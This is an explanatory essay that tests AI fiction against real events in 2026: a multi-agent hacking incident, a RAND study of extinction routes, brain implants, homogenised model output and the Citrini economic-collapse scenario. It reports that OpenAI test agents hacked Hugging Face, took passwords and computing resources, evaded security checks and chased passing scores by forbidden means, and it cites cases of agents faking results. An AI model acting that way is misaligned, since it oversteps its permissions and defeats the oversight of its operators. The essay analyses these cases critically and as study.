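| Means | Missiles, then armed robots | Hacking |
| Result | Most of humanity dies | Most of the agents stopped running, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |

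Skynet and the agents are most alike in their goals. People gave both a task, and both pursued it, or something close to it, in ways their makers had not allowed. Neither needed to hate anyone to do this. The incident is good evidence for the second step of the argument, that a system's goals may differ from ours, because the instructions were clear about the permitted method and hundreds of agents worked towards a passing score instead.

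The evidence for instrumental convergence is mixed. The agents collected passwords and computing resources that might be useful later, as the theory predicts. But they did not cling to survival as Skynet does. Some agreed to experiments that would end their runs or ruin their chances, so that others could learn about the scorer. Several of these had little working time left or expected to fail anyway, so they gave up less than it seems.

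The incident also fell short of a full loss of control. The agents evaded automatic security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they tried to deceive humans. Early on 12 July many agents stopped at once, probably because something outside shut them down. When Hugging Face cut off the others the next day, some wrote that they would wait for the service to come back.

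The films hurry through human decisions, but those decisions mattered a great deal in this case. In late June, agents had already gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system and used it to leave messages. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, replaced the system and approved a restart on 7 July. The new agents were exchanging messages by the following day.

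*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, concludes that humans are the real problem and that the bots never left their handlers' control. According to the column, OpenAI deliberately disabled safeguards that would have prevented the hack. The column also quotes Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, who objects to talk of rogue agents that scheme and escape from cages, and blames the people "who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

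The investigators confirm that OpenAI had switched off one model's filters for hacking requests during the tests. They did not study whether the filters would have stopped the attack, because their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how well safeguards worked. Mitchell's warning about language is fair, since words like "rogue" remind readers of the film's plot. But careless testing doesn't rule out a problem with the agents. It is odd to describe isolated systems as "under control" when they spent days organising an attack together, and the tests were unsafe partly because the agents did things that OpenAI had neither asked for nor expected.

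The investigation has weaknesses. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and those agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators took no payment and say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not study how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The attack was not unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

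### Could an AI kill everyone?

Losing control of a hacking test is a long way from extinction, and some sceptics doubt that an AI could cover the distance even if it tried. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, studied the question with an engineer and a mathematician. He describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in 2025. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could, using three well-known dangers:

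- Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, people are too numerous and too spread out for the blasts, the fallout and the resulting winter to kill them all.
- Pathogens could plausibly do it. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of diseases might come close to 100 percent. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
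- Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would not, if an AI could have them manufactured without anyone noticing.

The team also concluded that the AI would need to do four things to succeed. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society had collapsed.

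RAND and the films agree that a nuclear war would leave survivors. In the films, Skynet has to build an army of robots to hunt them down. The robots, which look silly as a picture of AI risk, fill the gap that RAND found in a plan to kill everyone with nuclear weapons.

Others use Vermeer's conclusion less cautiously than he states it. The Los Angeles Times column says the researchers thought they should probably rule out extinction. Vermeer himself writes that causing extinction would be immensely difficult but that it is "not absurd to say it could" happen. He adds that somebody might accidentally build an AI with all four abilities. He opposes halting AI development, because people care about its benefits, and he supports research on AI safety.

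He is harsher about numerical estimates of the risk. The same column quotes him as saying they look like forecasts by qualified people but are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a similar complaint in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). In 2023, one group of nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 percent. A study of 89 forecasters and other experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. Véliz infers from the spread that the forecasters are clueless.

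The estimates vary partly because the questions cover different outcomes and dates. Doubts about the method apply to low estimates as much as high ones. Véliz thinks the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody has a clue.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, answered RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It mainly objects that an advanced AI would not be confined to the three routes RAND examined. A team's failure to find a route does not show that none exists, especially if the attacker would be much cleverer than the team. This logic is correct and limits what RAND's study can prove, but it does not show that another route exists. Readers of the reply asked for a concrete example, and one remarked that even a very intelligent machine would have a limited set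 of tools.

The Observatory's other argument is more useful because it returns to the question of control. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had gained that kind of power could take its time over whatever came next, so the dangerous threshold is much lower than the one RAND tested. The example makes taking control look too easy, since the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already inside the country and could bomb more cities. An AI would need some equivalent of that army, or people willing to act for it. These correspond to two abilities on RAND's list, controlling physical systems and persuading human helpers, which an AI would need long before it tried to kill everyone.

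## What real developments does the Borg stand for?

The Borg story is harder to compare with a real risk than the Terminator story, because it combines several. Under this heading, *Bad Robot* lists dangers that range from the loss of private thought to hackers who seize the network and enslave everyone on it. Most of the list comes down to four fears:

- Implants link people's minds to machines.
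- People stop judging for themselves because they rely on AI.
- People come to think and express themselves alike.
- Whoever runs the network controls everyone on it.

In *Star Trek*, all four happen at once when the Borg assimilate somebody. Outside fiction, a person without an implant can still rely on a chatbot, write like its other users and depend on the company that runs it. Someone who judged the Borg story by the state of brain implants would probably conclude that it is far off, and would miss the other three fears.

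The series clearly shows the implants and the central control. It also shows sameness, but only as something the Collective imposes. It mostly leaves out reliance, because a Borg drone loses its judgement all at once and the audience never sees anyone's judgement weaken from lack of use.

### What brain implants can do

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and translates it into text or commands for a computer. One of the best-documented users is a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that has paralysed him and made his speech very hard to understand. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly two years of his life with an implant. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software estimates which speech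 sounds he is attempting, and a language model turns them into the most likely words.

He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. When the researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99 percent of the words right. Everyday use was harder, and by his own strict rating, 53 percent of his sentences came out exactly right, 13 percent were right after he corrected them, and 26 percent were mostly right.

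This is one case, and the man's implant is not much like a Borg's. Its wires pass through his skin, and his carers spend about 20 minutes a day connecting it. People usually talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so the implant is a great improvement for him but would slow most people down. Typing by implant is slower still, with a top speed of 22 words a minute in Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026).

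Companies are trying to turn such systems into products. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes a wireless implant that more than 30 people have received. In November 2026 the company announced that American regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device. The implant remains experimental, according to Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. According to Hindustan Times' *China wants to get inside your head*, Chinese regulators approved a simpler implant in March 2026 that rests on the surface of the brain and helps patients use their hands, the first of its kind to go on sale anywhere.

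None of these implants puts thoughts into anyone's head or connects one person's brain to another's. The closest thing to a Collective in 2026 was the group of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it contained no people.

The fear of losing private thought is slightly better founded. Most speech implants detect attempts to move the mouth and throat, but the company Paradromics has begun a trial of one that also records imagined speech. The company's chief scientist says in News India Times' *She lost her voice. A brain implant figures out what she wants to say* that researchers can distinguish between attempted speech, imagined speech and listening. They may not always succeed, however. *Don't put words in my mouth* warns that hearing speech can falsely activate an interface.

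An implant can also give its user words they never chose. Because a language model completes the sentence, mistakes can come out as fluent English. The man with ALS marked one such sentence, "we were to understand or figure out in that moment", as wrong. Unlike a Borg drone, he can correct these sentences and switch on a privacy mode that stops the researchers from recording.

### The argument for merging with machines

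Some of the people who fund this work want it to go far beyond medicine. In Silicon Valley the hoped-for union of human and artificial intelligence is known as "the Merge", as Vance, in *The Merge*, explains. Musk has argued for it for years, roughly as follows:

1. AI will become much more intelligent than people, who could end up like the great apes, confined to small corners of the world.
2. People communicate with computers very slowly, especially when they are the ones sending the information. If this continues, they will become useless.
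3. A fast link to the brain would let people keep up by joining their intelligence to the machine's.
4. If many people have such a link, governments and large corporations will not be able to keep the most powerful intelligence for themselves.

Musk made the point about speed at a 2017 conference, which Fortune (2017) reported, and the point about monopoly in an interview covered in Axios' *Elon Musk*. Sam Altman seems to share at least part of the ambition. He co-founded Merge Labs, and OpenAI, which he runs, has invested in it. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* says the new firm wants to bridge "biological and artificial intelligence" through much faster interfaces. The firm has raised $252 million but is still at an early stage of research, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*.

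The third step is the weakest. A faster connection lets a person send and receive more, but it doesn't make the person think faster. If the machine's judgement is better than its user's, the user either checks its suggestions and slows it down, or accepts them without checking, which is the loss of independent judgement that the Borg story warns about. Musk could answer that the human would still supply the goals. That may be right, but a person can do that by typing and doesn't need a faster connection.

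The fourth step depends on who makes the implants. A link to AI spreads power only if its users control it, and a person with a company's hardware in their skull cannot easily change suppliers. Forlini (2026), in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, asks what people will surrender when companies stand between their minds and machines. Musk proposes implants as a defence against monopoly, but he owns one of these companies and could gain a share of a monopoly himself.

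### Relying on AI without an implant

Musk told Axios that phones and computers already give people a digital layer on their minds. If so, researchers can study the effects of relying on it now. The obvious test is to give people an AI, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how chatbots affect learning among nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, and published the results in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Some pupils practised mathematics with a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 percent and the hint-giving one by 127 percent. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Compared with pupils who had practised with only books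 and notes, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower, and those who had received hints scored about the same.

The experiment is good evidence that an AI can improve someone's work while they learn less from doing it. However, it covered only a few lessons in one subject at one school, with a model that is now old. It also used a mathematics exam, which measures skill, while the Borg story is about the broader ability to form an opinion and disagree. Somebody could forget how to solve equations and keep that ability. The result for the hint-giving chatbot suggests that the harm depends on the design of the product, which is encouraging.

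### Are models, and people, becoming more alike?

Many people now ask chatbots for ideas as well as facts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 questions with no single right answer that people had asked a chatbot, and 15 percent involved brainstorming. If different models give everyone similar ideas, people's own ideas might converge too.

To see how similar the answers are, the researchers asked more than 70 language models 100 of these questions and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They then used a program that converts texts into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and scored how closely the lists matched. A score of 1 means two lists match perfectly, and a score near 0 means the texts have almost nothing in common.

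A model's answers to the same question were very alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the same family produced exactly the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

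The scores look less dramatic next to a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of randomly paired answers, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference. But two answers to the same question will share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used the original answers to measure the similarity of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas.

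| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different questions | About 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas | 20% to 32%, depending on how the ideas are sorted |
| Same question, same model (Jiang and colleagues) | 61% |

Much of the similarity comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the models' answers still exceed 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

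The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and found two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of answers and the weaver in 13.6 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and there were many rarer images. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the description of two groups is wrong. This is little relief for someone worried about sameness, because about four out of five answers still used the same image.

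Neither team knows whether people would do better. The river has been a popular metaphor for time since the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to answer three of the questions, but gave up because they suspected that a language model had written most of the replies. The pilot was small and the suspicion is unconfirmed, but the episode shows how difficult it has become to measure unaided human writing.

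The sameness of the models' answers also depends on their instructions. When the researchers told the models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers could classify fewer of the answers.

All of this concerns machines, but Schaeffer and colleagues also cite several studies in which researchers argue that the worry about human expression is real. In one, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories, either alone or with one or more story ideas from GPT-4, and 600 others to rate the results. Raters found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, and the weaker writers gained most, but the AI-assisted stories also resembled each other more than the unaided ones did.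 The experiment does not show that the writers' imaginations had changed, because nobody tested what they wrote afterwards without help.

### Who controls the network?

In the Borg story, whoever runs the shared system has power and uses it by giving orders. A company that runs a chatbot also has power over its users, but it can influence them less noticeably. Schaeffer and colleagues note that providers can add standing instructions to a model, or reword people's requests, without the users doing anything. They mention this as an easy way to make answers more varied. A provider could use the same method to favour an opinion or a product, and the change would reach every user at once.

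This shows that the means exist, but not that a company has used them to control people. Unlike drones, users can switch to a competitor, though this protects them less if the competitor's model gives much the same answers. Whether a few companies or governments could gain lasting power through AI is a larger question, and it does not depend on linking anyone's thoughts.

### Force and choice

The greatest mismatch between the Borg and the real developments is that the Borg assimilate people by force. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, volunteered for his Neuralink implant and in January 2024 became the first person to receive one. Vance reports that Arbaugh was a little hesitant at first, but the prospect of texting and playing video games again won him over, and he loved the idea of becoming a cyborg. Card and colleagues' participant used his implant on 444 of 653 days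 and left it off on the others. The writers who took ideas from GPT-4 wrote better stories as a result.

An invasion is something people can resist, but it is much harder to object to a tool that helps its user today and may cause harm only later, or only when millions of people have the same one. A warning about the Borg could lead someone to refuse an implant that would restore their speech, while seeing no reason to worry about a homework chatbot.

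Choice is also a matter of degree. If Musk is right that people without a link to AI will become useless, they may feel they have to get one to keep their jobs, and consent given under that pressure counts for less.

The Borg seem to come up far less often than the Terminator in arguments about AI. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, the fear that AI might make people inhuman was also much less familiar than the fear of an uprising. Even the researchers who borrowed the word "hivemind" applied it to software that repeats itself, not to joined minds. The Borg comparison is still useful for asking who could read, alter or disconnect a brain implant. It is a poor guide to reliance and sameness, because it makes people look for a loss of freedom that the victim would notice immediately.

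## Could AI's success collapse the economy, as the stories say?

The famous story of AI causing economic collapse is an essay rather than a film. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published by Citrini Research in February 2026, is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028. In it, American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 percent from its peak. The crisis happens because AI does everything that investors hoped it would.

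Citrini is a small research firm that James van Geelen founded in 2023. Alap Shah, an investment manager, suggested the idea, and the firm credits him as co-author. Citrini calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface, and ends by reminding readers that it is still February 2026 and that some of the events in it certainly won't happen. Some journalists treated it as a forecast anyway. DL News, a cryptocurrency news site, wrote that the report "estimates that AI will decimate jobs and the world economy".

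Prominent people share the underlying fear. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, who called mass unemployment from AI "a potential crisis on the horizon". It also cites a report in which Senator Bernie Sanders's office warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. Citrini adds an explanation of how job losses could lead to a financial crisis.

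### From layoffs to a crash

The mechanism has five links:

1. Firms replace office workers with AI. Coding tools improve sharply in late 2025, and the layoffs begin in early 2026. At first profits and share prices rise, and firms put the savings into more AI.
2. The workers spend less. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and arrivals like her push down the pay of existing drivers. People who still have office jobs save more in case they are next. Citrini says the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, so the loss of a few well-paid jobs costs shops and restaurants a great deal.
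3. Firms that lose sales buy more AI to cut their costs. ServiceNow, a real software company, charges its customers per user, so in the essay it loses revenue whenever a customer lays people off. It responds by laying off 15 percent of its own staff and spending the savings on AI. This leads back to the first link, in a loop with "no natural brake".
4. Loans fail. Investment funds have lent heavily to software companies, on the assumption that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In September 2027 Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. Life insurers hold much of this kind of debt, so the losses threaten household savings. Markets crash in November.
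5. Mortgages come under strain. Lenders had assumed that borrowers would go on earning roughly the same salaries for up to 30 years. By June 2028 house prices in San Francisco are 11 percent lower than a year earlier, and more borrowers are paying late.

The memo ends before the fifth link breaks. Late payments are still well below their 2008 level, and the narrator only fears a mortgage crisis later in the year. If it came, he would expect stocks to fall about as far as the 57 percent they lost in the global financial crisis. By June 2028, the economy in the memo is in a severe recession with a credit crisis. That is much milder than the economic story in *Bad Robot*, which ends in wars over resources and a permanent underclass.

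The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, points out that the Citrini essay combines two claims, one about which jobs and industries AI will disrupt and another about how that will affect the whole economy. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second, as several of the essay's critics more or less do.

### Did the essay move the stock market?

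Citrini published the essay on a Sunday. On Monday, 23 February, the S&P 500 fell 1 percent to 6,837.75, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7 percent and the Nasdaq composite fell 1.1 percent, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026).

Investors had other news to worry about. The Supreme Court had struck down most of President Trump's tariffs on the Friday before. Trump announced a new 10 percent tariff that same day and raised it to 15 percent on Saturday (CommBank, *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact*, 2026). Semafor's *Stocks fall on US tariff uncertainty* (2026) attributed the fall to the tariffs. Horner's *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns* (2026) also cites Anthropic's promotion of new features in its programming tool Claude Code, which hurt the shares of IBM and Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What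 to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

The timing does not settle whether the essay or the tariff news caused the fall, because both were public before trading began. *Stocks sell off as traders wake up to the realization* (Edwards, 2026) reported that contracts tracking the S&P 500 were down only 0.22 percent shortly after six that morning. The index then opened roughly flat and briefly rose. *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026), written at midday for Interactive Brokers, says that fears about AI then hit software shares and spread to financial ones. Traders had already had the weekend to think about tariffs, so this sequence slightly favours AI as the cause of the later fall.

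The best evidence that the essay itself affected share prices comes from individual companies. Blackstone, American Express and Capital One, all of which Citrini had mentioned, were among the financial companies whose shares fell most, according to The Edge Singapore. A stricter test would compare them with similar companies that the essay didn't mention.

The essay also reached investors who were already nervous. Fortune (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent on 12 February, ten days before the essay appeared, as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt. Citrini probably harmed the companies it named and contributed to the wider fall, but nobody can say how much of the 1 percent was due to tariffs. A fall in share prices shows what investors fear, but it is poor evidence that the scenario is likely.

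Shah had a financial interest in the subject. He told Bloomberg that his firm generally holds bets against businesses it expects AI to disrupt (Taipei Times, 2026). He also proposed a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion the job losses.

### What happens when wages become profit?

A small example shows how much of the loop is plausible. Suppose firms pay 100 in wages and workers spend 90 percent of their income, while owners spend 40 percent of theirs. The firms then replace some workers with AI, and 10 of the 100 becomes profit. Workers spend 9 less and owners spend 4 more, so consumption falls from 90 to 85, not counting what owners already spent. The percentages are invented, but economists commonly assume that workers spend a larger share of their income than owners do.

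Whether sales keep falling after this first loss of 5 depends on how firms respond. If they accept lower profits, owners spend a little less, but if they protect their profits by cutting wages again, workers spend a lot less. The table shows the effects of each choice over repeated rounds, assuming that prices, investment and government policy do not change.

| Wages that firms cut for each 1 of lost sales | Further fall in consumption for each 1 of lost sales | Total fall in consumption, including the first 5 |
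|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | About 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | About 14 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 1 | No limit |

In the first three rows, each round is smaller than the one before, and the decline eventually stops. The decline becomes a spiral only if firms cut wages by at least 6 for every 5 of sales they lose, so that their profits rise while their sales fall. One firm might manage this for a while, but for all firms to do it round after round, AI would have to be able to take over jobs as fast as customers disappeared.

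But a fall of 14 would already be a disaster, so Citrini doesn't need an endless loop to get a crisis. It needs the usual brakes to fail. There are at least four of them:

- Investment. After the first change, workers and owners together save 5 more than they did. If firms invest an extra 5 in data centres or anything else, total spending does not fall at all.
- Prices. If AI makes goods cheaper and firms pass the savings on, a price cut of just under 6 percent lets people buy as much with 85 as they used to buy with 90.
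- Government. If the state borrows about 5.6 and gives it to people who spend 90 percent of it, the missing 5 comes back.
- New jobs. Each 1 that moves from profits back into wages, because owners hire people for new kinds of work, adds 0.5 to consumption.

Citrini replies to most of these points. In its scenario, Congress argues about relief while tax receipts fall 12 percent below projections. The new jobs are few and badly paid because AI can do most of the work that displaced people would have moved into. Lower prices would help less than the example suggests, since a mortgage payment stays the same when groceries get cheaper.

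The essay is weakest on investment. In its illustration, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI later spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. It saves $30 million on wages but puts only half of that into AI. Demand collapses only if the company's owners leave much of the other half unspent. The AI suppliers also spend what they receive on chips, electricity and buildings. Some of this money goes abroad, and Taiwan and South Korea do very well in the essay, so American demand could fall further than the world's. But the essay's term "Ghost GDP", for output that never circulates through the real economy, is misleading, because the money does circulate, though less of it goes to office workers.

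### Why might firms keep going?

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why executives may continue layoffs even if they can see that doing so will lose them customers. In the paper's mathematical model, identical firms sell to the same customers, and each firm decides how many of its workers to replace.

If a worker costs 100 and an AI does the same work for 30, a firm saves 70 by switching. If the worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on what these firms sell, each replacement costs the firms 35 in sales (half of the 70 in pay that the worker doesn't recover). When ten firms share this loss equally, the firm that switched bears only 3.5 of it.

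Each further job is harder to automate than the last. A firm that considers only its own profit keeps automating until the extra difficulty costs it 66.5, which is the saving of 70 minus its own 3.5 in lost sales. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full 35 in lost sales and stop earlier, when the difficulty costs 35. Acting separately, they automate 1.9 times as much as would be best for them jointly, and this ratio approaches two as the number of firms grows. The model's formulas imply that, at a ratio of two, lost sales and the cost of automating use up the entire saving, leaving the firms no richer than before they began. A monopolist avoids this because it bears the whole loss itself.

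Firms that foresee the problem would still replace workers, because doing so is profitable for each firm whatever its rivals do. An agreement to hold back would fail because every firm would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. The tax on each replacement would equal the sales other firms lose because of it, or 31.5 in the example. Universal basic income would support people's living standards but would not change what each firm gains from a layoff.

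The model is good support for Citrini's claim that sensible decisions by individual firms can add up to a bad result. But its firms choose only once, and sales fall in proportion to the layoffs, so there is no spiral. In this example, the firms would also replace some workers even if they acted together. The basic version assumes that owners buy nothing from these firms. If owners spend some of their profits there, the problem gets smaller but doesn't go away.

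Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, describes three possible outcomes of the loop over time. In the first, new work for people appears at least as fast as AI takes over existing work. In the second, the share of national income that goes to wages falls and then settles at a lower level. In the third, that share falls faster and faster until the government steps in. The outcome depends on how quickly AI improves, firms adopt it, and new kinds of work appear.

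This is a useful way to divide the possibilities, and Chen calls the exercise a stress test rather than a forecast. The exact threshold between the second and third outcomes is less trustworthy, because in the equation Chen uses to derive it, replacing workers faster makes the economy more stable, which is the opposite of what Chen concludes.

### Citadel Securities' rebuttal

The economist Tyler Cowen thought that very little of the essay was "based on sound macroeconomics", according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). The fullest reply came two days after the essay from Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, which made three main arguments.

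The first concerns how quickly AI spreads. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. Surveys showed no jump in the share of Americans who use AI at work every day. Even if an AI can improve itself, firms will not necessarily reorganise any faster.

The second is that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than firms use today. If all firms tried at once, the price of computing power would rise until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks, and the replacement would stop there. Frank Flight, who wrote the rebuttal, later argued in *The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026) that shortages of computing power and electricity limit AI more than the models' abilities do.

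The third argument comes from national accounting. If an economy produces more, consumers, investing firms, the government or foreigners must be buying the extra output, so production cannot keep rising while total demand collapses. Citadel Securities adds that owners spend or invest some of their profits, and that governments in democracies would probably act.

According to the rebuttal, a lasting slump would require five things at once: much faster adoption of AI, nearly total replacement of human labour, no government response, hardly any new investment, and unlimited growth in computing power.

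The accounting argument is right about "Ghost GDP" but does not refute the rest of the scenario. In Citrini's timeline, real output has shrunk for two quarters by mid-2027, so nobody has to buy a growing quantity of goods. Productivity can still rise during such a slump because it measures output per hour worked rather than total output.

Nearly total replacement is also too strict a condition. In the example above, moving a tenth of wages into profits cuts consumption by more than 5 percent if nothing offsets it, and unemployment in Citrini's scenario is only 10.2 percent. The conditions about investment and government are much better, because both could slow a collapse and the essay has to rule them out. Citadel Securities gives reasons to expect a response but doesn't show that it would arrive in time. A government that acts after two years could prevent a permanent slump but still be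 too late to prevent a crash.

Van Geelen answered part of this in a podcast interview on 28 February. According to an online summary of Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), he doubted that S-curves from consumer technology apply here, since firms can receive AI agents as new features in software they already use, and the cost of running AI is falling fast. This is a reasonable answer on speed, but it doesn't address the argument about investment. The summary also says the authors gave the scenario a probability of 10 to 15 percent, which is hard to test without knowing which parts of the story would have to come true, and by when.

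Ken Griffin of Citadel Securities has since changed his mind about AI's abilities. In January he dismissed as hype a forecast that half of entry-level jobs would disappear within five years. By May he was telling a Stanford audience that AI agents were doing in hours or days work that usually takes people with master's degrees and doctorates in finance weeks or months (Fortune, 2026). He put the gains in software engineering at a more modest 15 to 25 percent. Griffin's account supports Smith's first claim, about which jobs AI can disrupt, and is compatible with Citadel Securities' rejection of the second.

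### Evidence from the job market in 2026

When Citrini published, American unemployment was 4.28 percent, and job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year earlier, according to Citadel Securities. In May, Citi's *Markets Edition* (2026) reported minimal evidence that AI was destroying jobs across the economy. Employment had grown in some of the sectors most vulnerable to AI.

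Young workers are the exception. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen track them in research known as "Canaries". In their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

These findings are consistent, because young people in exposed jobs are such a small part of the workforce that even a large gap among them barely changes the national figures. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Xupeng Chen lists three ways AI can reduce wage income: firms can lay people off, pay them less, or stop hiring. A hiring freeze will probably come first and is the hardest to notice, since nobody loses a job. The gap among young workers is what one would expect if a freeze had begun, but it could have other causes. For instance, many companies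 hired too many people during the pandemic and may now be compensating by hiring fewer beginners.

Citrini's loop, though, depends on highly paid people cutting back on houses, holidays and restaurant meals, and a 23-year-old who cannot find a first office job was never spending that much. Evidence for the loop would have to show experienced professionals losing income and therefore spending less, and the firms that lost those sales replacing more staff with AI.

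Some companies say they are replacing experienced staff with AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 workers in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Such statements are weak evidence of why a company laid people off, because investors would rather hear that AI replaced workers than that the company had hired too many.

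The essay's scenario includes dates that readers can check. In it, US job openings fall below 5.5 million in October 2026, and the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. If neither happens by then, at least the scenario's timing is wrong.

### A decline without a collapse

Wages can lag behind output for decades without a crash. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. The name refers to Friedrich Engels, who had noticed the pattern. Allen thinks Britain and the United States have been in another such pause since the early 1970s.

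The earlier example can produce the same result. If 10 moves from wages to profits and firms invest an extra 5, total spending stays the same and there is no recession, but workers consume 81 instead of 90. If this happened several times over a generation, the economy could keep growing while most of the gains went to owners. The unemployment rate might show little of this, because official statistics would count Citrini's former product manager as employed even though she now drives for Uber at a quarter of her old salary. The share of income that goes to wages, the pay of people who change occupation and the number of entry-level openings would be better signs.

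By Citrini's figures, the wage share of the American economy fell from 64 percent in 1974 to 56 percent in 2024, and no collapse followed. In the essay, it then drops to 46 percent in four years. The imagined fall is only slightly larger than the real one but more than ten times as fast, so much of the disagreement between Citrini and its critics is about speed. Over fifty years, workers can retrain or retire, lenders can adjust to lower incomes, and governments can change what they tax, but very little of that can happen in four years.

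## Does a detailed story make an outcome seem likelier than it is?

Adding a detail to a story about the future can never make the story more probable, and usually makes it less so. An AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, and only some involve a company that hides a failed safety test. So "a company hides a failed safety test, and its AI causes a catastrophe" cannot be more likely than "an AI causes a catastrophe". The probability that A and B both happen is never higher than the probability that A happens (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)), because A happens in every future where both do.

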